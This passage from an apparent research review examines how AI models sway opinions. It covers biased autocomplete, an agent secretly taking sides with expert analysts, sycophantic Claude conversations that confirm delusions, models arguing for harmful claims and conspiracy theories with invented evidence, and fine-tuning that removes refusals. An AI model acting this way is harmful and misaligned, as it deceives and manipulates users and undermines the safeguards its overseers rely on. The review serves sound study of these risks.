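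A campaign can thus write pages that a chatbot will cite in its answers, and reach voters who would never open the campaign's texts or visit its website. The study has an obvious commercial slant, since a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned it and an AI-marketing company did the research. It also measured what chatbots cited and repeated, not whether anyone voted differently. But it describes a route to influence that avoids the bottleneck and would not show up in counts of AI-generated ads or text conversations.

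This route probably matters most in the contests where ordinary persuasion already works best. Long American ballots cover many offices and measures, and according to Stanford's project page, people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use a voter guide. A voter who asks a chatbot about the sixth judge on the ballot may have nothing else to go on, whereas a voter choosing a president also has a party, a family and years of news coverage.

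## Studies of gradual influence in everyday AI use

People mostly use AI assistants for tasks unrelated to elections, such as writing essays, analysing data or working out what to say to a partner. An assistant can influence their opinions and decisions during these tasks without anyone intending it. Experiments have found such effects within a single session. There is much less evidence that the effects last or that they push most users in the same direction, and no study has shown that AI use has changed the values of a whole population.

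### Writing with a biased assistant

One of the first experiments tested software that suggests how to continue a sentence. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them got suggestions from a language model set up to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for that answer in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

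Researchers at Cornell Tech later ran two experiments on biased AI autocomplete with more than 2,500 participants. *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help*, a summary of the results, uses an essay on standardised testing as an example. The writer accepts some suggestions, rejects or rewords others, and finishes with views closer to those the AI promoted without noticing the change. Other topics included the death penalty and fracking, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Telling participants about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference to the shift in their views.

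The later warning's failure is surprising, because by then participants knew about the bias and could have discounted it. Perhaps they had already put the opinion into their own words and come to regard it as theirs. They also had no explicit argument to resist, since the model only suggested the next few words, whereas people in the conversation experiments could see that a chatbot was arguing with them.

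The researchers chose the slant in all these studies, so the results show that a biased tool can change its users' opinions, but they don't show that ordinary writing tools have a consistent bias. The studies also measured opinions around the time of writing, and the changes may fade as quickly as those caused by a conversation.

*Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports a related experiment in which politically biased chatbots swayed people's opinions and decisions after only a few exchanges, whichever party those people supported. A shared slant could therefore move people with different starting views in the same direction. People who knew more about AI may have been better at resisting, so the effect might weaken as the public gains experience.

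### How an AI agent influenced experts

Professional analysts ought to be harder to influence than people writing a short essay. Anthropic tested this in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026). It asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

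Each analyst had to make four choices on which competent people could disagree. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. They did not tell the analysts that the agent had been assigned a side.

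In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, which the paper reports as an effect of 72 percentage points.

A coin flip also decided whether the agent would favour expanding or ending the service. This changed the final recommendations by 17 points, which was too little to rule out chance in such a small study. But the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, an agent can influence a decision by influencing how people measure the options, even if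 it never wins an argument about the decision itself.

Much of the 86% probably came from the agent stating its preference first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, reports that the agent did this in 77% of the decisions, before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed.

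The analysts also gave the agent little credit. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is a serious problem for surveys meant to detect value drift, since the people most affected might sincerely report that their views were their own.

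A first suggestion can sway experts even when it doesn't come from an AI. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal mentioned, which psychologists described in 1974. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that irrelevant anchors affect experts. A confident colleague might therefore have had much the same effect as Claude. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for a decade would presumably have had firmer opinions about how to measure its success.

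The study found a change in a set of choices that analysts made in about an hour. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. The result doesn't show that they would choose the same way next time, let alone that they now cared more about costs or large farms.

### A shared direction

The agent pushed different analysts in different directions because coin flips decided which side it favoured, but an ordinary agent would not do this. When the researchers gave it no side to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. This is some of the best evidence that everyday AI use could push people in the same direction, though it comes from a single task.

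Suppose that many teams use the agent without special instructions, and that they follow its own preferences as often as these analysts followed the assigned ones. If the four choices are independent of one another, the share of teams making the same four choices would be:

0.91 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.50

So about half the teams would make an identical set of choices, compared with one in sixteen if everyone flipped coins. Real analysts share textbooks and habits, so they would agree more often than chance even without AI. But with AI, much of their agreement would come from one model while looking like independent confirmation. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers warned of such a "false consensus".

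The same report contains the best argument for using the agent anyway. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had severe flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. A manager who banned the agent to preserve independent judgement would probably get worse work. The influence is harder to avoid because it comes with help that people have good reason to want. As a practical compromise, the researchers suggest that the agent give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering its own.

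### Whether models persuade without instructions

The experts' agent had secret instructions to take a side. Chang and colleagues studied how often a model argues for a position without such instructions. They trained a small model on harmless persuasion and also measured its behaviour before the training, and that earlier measurement is just as relevant to everyday use.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tried to persuade simulated doubters of 91% of harmless factual claims but only 23% of conspiracy theories. It never argued for claims that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as those endorsing torture. Its unprompted influence therefore mostly favoured the truth. On controversial questions it tried to persuade 78% of the time, but Chang and colleagues found that its replies were usually balanced, and they tested each claim in only one direction. A model that presents the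 other side to someone who has mentioned only one could therefore be counted as trying to persuade.

The researchers then tried to change the model's personality by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, a technique called steering. Making it more evil, more flattering or more inclined to invent things did not reliably make it more persuasive. Training had a much larger effect. After training on examples of evil behaviour, the model argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims and only 6% of the harmless facts. Training on honest arguments about harmless topics had a smaller effect, raising the share of plainly harmful claims it argued for from 0% to 4%. In one of those cases, the model suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

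An ordinary developer is unlikely to train a model to be evil, so the 4% is more relevant than the 82%. The experiment doesn't show how often larger commercial models do the same thing.

### Harmful influence in real conversations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million of people's own conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs of "disempowerment", defined as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and rate the rest from "none" to "severe".

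A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the ratings measure whether a conversation could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers looked separately for signs that this had happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
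|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates were higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

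These rates are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation Claude rated "moderate" could really be "mild" or "severe". The study also doesn't compare Claude's advice with human advice. Friends often agree too readily that someone's former partner was a terrible person, and nobody has measured whether Claude does this more often than friends do.

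### Why these influences may not add up

The most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs was by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought. In most of the worrying conversations, it was not promoting a view of its own. Some users described being watched and persecuted, and Claude told them that ordinary coincidences confirmed it. Others believed they were prophets or divine beings. Anthropic emphasises in its post about the research that people usually asked for this kind of response and accepted it with little resistance.

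Such influence can ruin a person's life, but it doesn't push a society in one direction. If a chatbot strengthens one user's belief in a government plot and another's belief in a plot by their relatives, average opinion may hardly change. The population would become more divided and perhaps less able to agree on facts. That outcome is closer to the loss of resilience in Kasirzadeh's scenario than to a common shift in values.

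Users asked Claude for value judgements, such as whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, and whether they should leave. Claude often gave a definite verdict, calling people "toxic" or telling users they deserved better. If it applies the same standards to everyone, many people could gradually adopt a similar idea of how much to tolerate in a marriage. But the study didn't measure whether Claude's advice generally favoured leaving or staying.

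The researchers detected no changes in users' values, but this is only partly reassuring. They could recognise a change only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted a new value would have no reason to do so. Even when users adopted false beliefs, which are easier to identify, most continued to believe them.

### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's scripts or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably.

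This suggests how a company could unintentionally make its model more influential. Developers often train models on people's preferences, and people tend to judge a reply before they have experienced its consequences. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. If several companies train on similar preferences, their models could all learn to flatter people and make decisions for them. The models would then all push users towards deferring to AI, even if those users ended up with different opinions.

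Companies can also train models to flatter users less. Anthropic says flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared. Yet in the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to report, so the remaining cases would make up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations. They also compared different conversations over time, so the increase doesn't show that any individual became more dependent.

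### Feedback between models and users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues explore whether people and AI models could reinforce the same mistaken belief in each other until it is locked in, meaning irreversibly entrenched. Under their hypothesis, a model learns a common belief from its users and repeats it to them. The users become more confident in it, and the next model learns from what they then write.

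Their mathematical model has a threshold at which this loop becomes dangerous:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Here *N* is the number of agents, counting people and AI, and the two λs (lambdas) measure how much people and AI trust each other. The left-hand side is roughly how much of a belief comes back to the group after passing through the AI. If it is below 1, the belief comes back weaker each time, so new evidence can still correct the group. If it is above 1, the belief comes back stronger each time, and people become more certain even though they are only hearing their own opinions again.

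The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's beliefs approached the truth. At exactly 1, they still tended towards it, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every simulation settled on a false belief. The change is abrupt, so a society might see few signs of trouble until shortly before the loop began pushing it towards false beliefs.

A group of 101 agents reaches the threshold when each λ is 0.1, and a group of 10,001 reaches it when each is only 0.01. But an AI that learns from millions of people probably gives each of them very little weight, so having millions of users doesn't necessarily put a chatbot and its users past the threshold. The formula shows how lock-in could occur, but nobody seems to have measured either kind of trust in a real population, so we can't use it to tell how close anyone is to lock-in.

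Qiu and colleagues also analyzed real conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of what people discussed dropped after new versions were released, which is consistent with their hypothesis. But a new version may also attract different users, or existing users may use it for different tasks, and either could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs.

Even a real fall in the diversity of opinion is not necessarily harmful. Opinions also converge when a group gets closer to the truth, so researchers cannot tell learning from lock-in by measuring diversity alone. If millions of people had debunking conversations like those that Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested, opinion would become more uniform and more accurate. AI can also make people less rigid, as in the dialogue experiment that made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. To show that convergence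 on a factual question is harmful, researchers therefore have to check what people are converging on. This is much harder for moral questions, since there may be no agreed answer to check against.

### Following people for longer

To show value drift across a population, researchers would need to find that AI users' values had changed together, that the change lasted, and that AI had caused it. No existing study shows all three. The writing experiments and the study of experts establish causation but measure only a short session, while the Claude data cover real use but have no control group.

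Some research follows people over time, but little of it measures their values. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a speaker from the UK's AI Security Institute describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and the emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefits. This is evidence that repeated use can change people's habits, even in ways they don't enjoy, but the studies provide little evidence about whether their moral or political opinions changed.

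In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 57 scientists evaluate research ideas in two rounds, and the scientists rated the same idea higher in the second round. Working with AI-generated ideas may have made them more generous, or they may have become used to the task. A study that asks the same people twice also needs a control group working without AI to separate these explanations.

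Updates to popular models could provide a natural experiment. When a company replaces a model, millions of users may start getting different answers to the same question at about the same time. Researchers could survey users and similar non-users before and after the change. If only the users' opinions shifted, and shifted towards the new model's position, this would be much better evidence of drift than a general change in public opinion. The comparison would work less well if the model also influenced non-users through the articles they read and the friends they talked to, because both groups would then shift.

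Outside researchers currently have limited means of studying gradual influence. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, while public collections contain more casual conversations. In a pilot project, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use and gave them aggregate results. Such results help show what people ask, but to find out whether users' values have changed, researchers would also have to survey them away from the chatbot, along with people who don't use one.

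## Tests of usage policies and other ordinary safeguards

AI persuasion is an ordinary harm only if ordinary safeguards can control it. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, it relied on rules for customers, rules for the model, action against accounts that break the rules, and labels on AI-made content. Researchers have since tested whether models will argue for harmful or false positions. Most models did, despite their developers' rules, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually would not promote conspiracy theories.

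### Rules for customers

The OpenAI usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbid manipulation, political campaigning, fraud, impersonation, election interference, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. The latest changes mostly concerned other subjects, such as training rival models and protecting children.

The campaigning rule depends more on how a campaign uses the model than on what its messages claim. OpenAI lets a candidate brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. But nobody may use its models to mass-produce campaign texts, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI also forbids messages tailored to particular voters, even if a person reviews each one. The texting systems that campaigns used in the 2026 midterms would break these rules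 if they ran on OpenAI's models, even if their messages were accurate. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Delphi's client was a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money in support of a candidate. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. OpenAI enforced its rule, but the super PAC may simply have switched to another model.

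Provenance labels have an even narrower use, because text loses its label when someone copies it into a message, and most AI-made campaign videos in the midterms had no label. The Cornell Tech experiments on biased autocomplete found that even a clear warning may not help.

### Rules for the model

The Model Spec matters more for value drift because it describes how OpenAI's models should behave even when no customer is doing anything wrong. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the company's red lines unchanged.

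Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it should not take one just because it guesses the user would like to hear that view. That rule targets flattery, the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs in Anthropic's study of real conversations.

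The new Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. This is a good rule for a single conversation, but a model that gives millions of people the same gentle reminder could still change how a society handles quarrels, even if everyone makes their own choice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, which are common in persuasion.

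OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting a range of political opinions. A model can apparently give balanced answers to open questions and still produce manipulative content on request.

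### Whether models agree to argue for harm

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested this willingness. For their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, they wrote 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to calls for torture and mass murder. They told each model to convince a user of a claim. GPT-4o played the user, who strongly doubted the claim, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. The researchers counted attempts rather than successes because an argument that fails with one listener may work on a more vulnerable one.

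Every model argued for the harmless claims, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control of AI. They differed most on the plainly harmful claims. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30% of these claims and GPT-4o for more than half. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so even more often. Models from the same company could behave very differently, even though the same usage policies covered them.

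Kowal and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for direct help with 100 of the harmful acts. It refused every time, though it had tried to persuade the simulated user to commit 59 of them. OpenAI had evidently trained the model much better to refuse help with a murder than to avoid recommending one, so the problem looks more neglected than impossible to fix.

The refusals that did exist were easy to remove. OpenAI lets customers train its models further and checks the training data for harmful material, but the researchers used a technique that gets past those checks. The training reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of harm, to 2% or less.

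The users in this test were simulated, and the models had instructions to persuade them. The results show how models respond to requests for harmful persuasion, but not whether the persuasion would work on real people.

### Promoting conspiracy theories to real people

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot affected 3,996 Americans' belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The researchers' automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

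The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. In all but the third, the researchers gave the models permission to lie.

| Model arguing for the theory | Conversations in which it tried to persuade | False claims | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
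| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model was already willing to promote the theories. It was also about as good at raising belief in them as at lowering it, and its arguments against them lowered belief by 12.9 points. But large drops in belief were more common than large increases. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

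Participants did not penalise the AI for misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. A company that waits for users to complain would therefore miss much of this kind of harm.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the average increase in belief in a conspiracy theory by about three-fifths. In 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and it often argued against it instead, which lowered belief by about 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. The instruction did not significantly weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

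A propagandist would leave that instruction out, so it works as a safeguard only if the company builds something like it into the model. GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that this is possible. Although the researchers had told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. But it complied in about a fifth of conversations, which is a high failure rate if someone can keep trying. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the newer models from OpenAI and Google.

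Corrections also worked. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below where it had started. This supports the view that people can recover from persuasion, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came immediately, addressed exactly what each person had heard, and came with an admission of deception, none of which a propagandist's victims would be likely to get.

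False beliefs may also spread less easily than corrections. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to publish it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People were apparently more cautious about what they would say publicly than about what they believed. But nobody published anything in the experiment, and a propagandist could use fake accounts to spread a theory even if the people who came to believe it didn't post about it.

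### What the safeguards miss

A company cannot monitor or ban someone who runs a model on their own computer. OpenAI has published models that anyone can download, including gpt-oss-20b. It can train such a model to refuse, but users can train the refusals away, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o even though its weights were not public.

Rules about accuracy also miss arguments that are true but one-sided. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have secretly experimented on their own citizens, without adding that there is no evidence they are doing so with aircraft trails.

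When a model influences people without anyone misusing it, only the Model Spec applies. The conspiracy experiments give mixed evidence about who would be most affected, since frequent AI users were harder to persuade but people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. Regular use might make people more resistant, although frequent users may have differed from the others to begin with.

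OpenAI's usage policies bind only its customers, so they do not protect users from a slant that OpenAI itself introduces. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI argued that models should not choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This restraint is welcome, but the company still trains the model and decides what counts as an objective answer. Costello and colleagues warn that if designers told their models to mislead the public, the models would comply and probably succeed.

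Outsiders can look for such a slant by comparing a model's behaviour with its published rules, as *SpecEval* did. OpenAI's usage policies allow research and benchmarking but forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and they don't define the boundary between them. A company that relies on ordinary safeguards ought to make it easy for others to check them.

### What a threshold before release would add

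Making persuasion a tracked category would add a test before a model's release and a threshold that could block the release. Published results would also let outsiders see whether models were becoming more persuasive. Kowal's and Costello's teams tested models already in use, and the usage policies did not require a company to withdraw a model that did badly.

However, the old category did not stop the release of GPT-4o, which had poor safeguards against harmful persuasion. OpenAI had rated the model only Medium, and the category blocked only models rated higher.

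A threshold would not close all the gaps in the ordinary safeguards either. It would be most valuable before a company released a model for download, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But it would not bind other developers. It would also do little about an unintended slant if evaluators only tested how well a model persuades when told to, as most experiments do. To detect a slant, they would also have to ask the model ordinary questions and check whether its answers shifted people's views in a consistent direction.

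One argument against a threshold is that nobody can measure persuasion well enough to set one. Kowal and colleagues found that an automated evaluator could usually tell whether a reply was an attempt to persuade, but it did no better than chance at grading the strength of the attempt on a 100-point scale. Experiments with people give usable numbers, but no one knows how many points of attitude change would lead to severe harm.

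A threshold might also hold back useful persuasion. GPT-4o was about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories as into them, so a limit on persuasive ability alone would restrict both. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied how to counter conspiracy theories while they are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. A company that made its model less convincing to pass a test could make it less useful for this work and for teaching.

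A narrower test would avoid much of this problem. Evaluators could leave the model's safeguards on, tell it to promote claims known to be false, and measure how far people's beliefs move. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 would have passed such a test and the other three models would have failed. No model would have been penalized for debunking. That experiment needed only about 320 participants per model, so a company could afford to repeat it before each major release. But the test only works on questions with a settled answer. If a model changed people's views on how many immigrants a country should admit, evaluators could measure the change but could not agree on whether it was a mistake.
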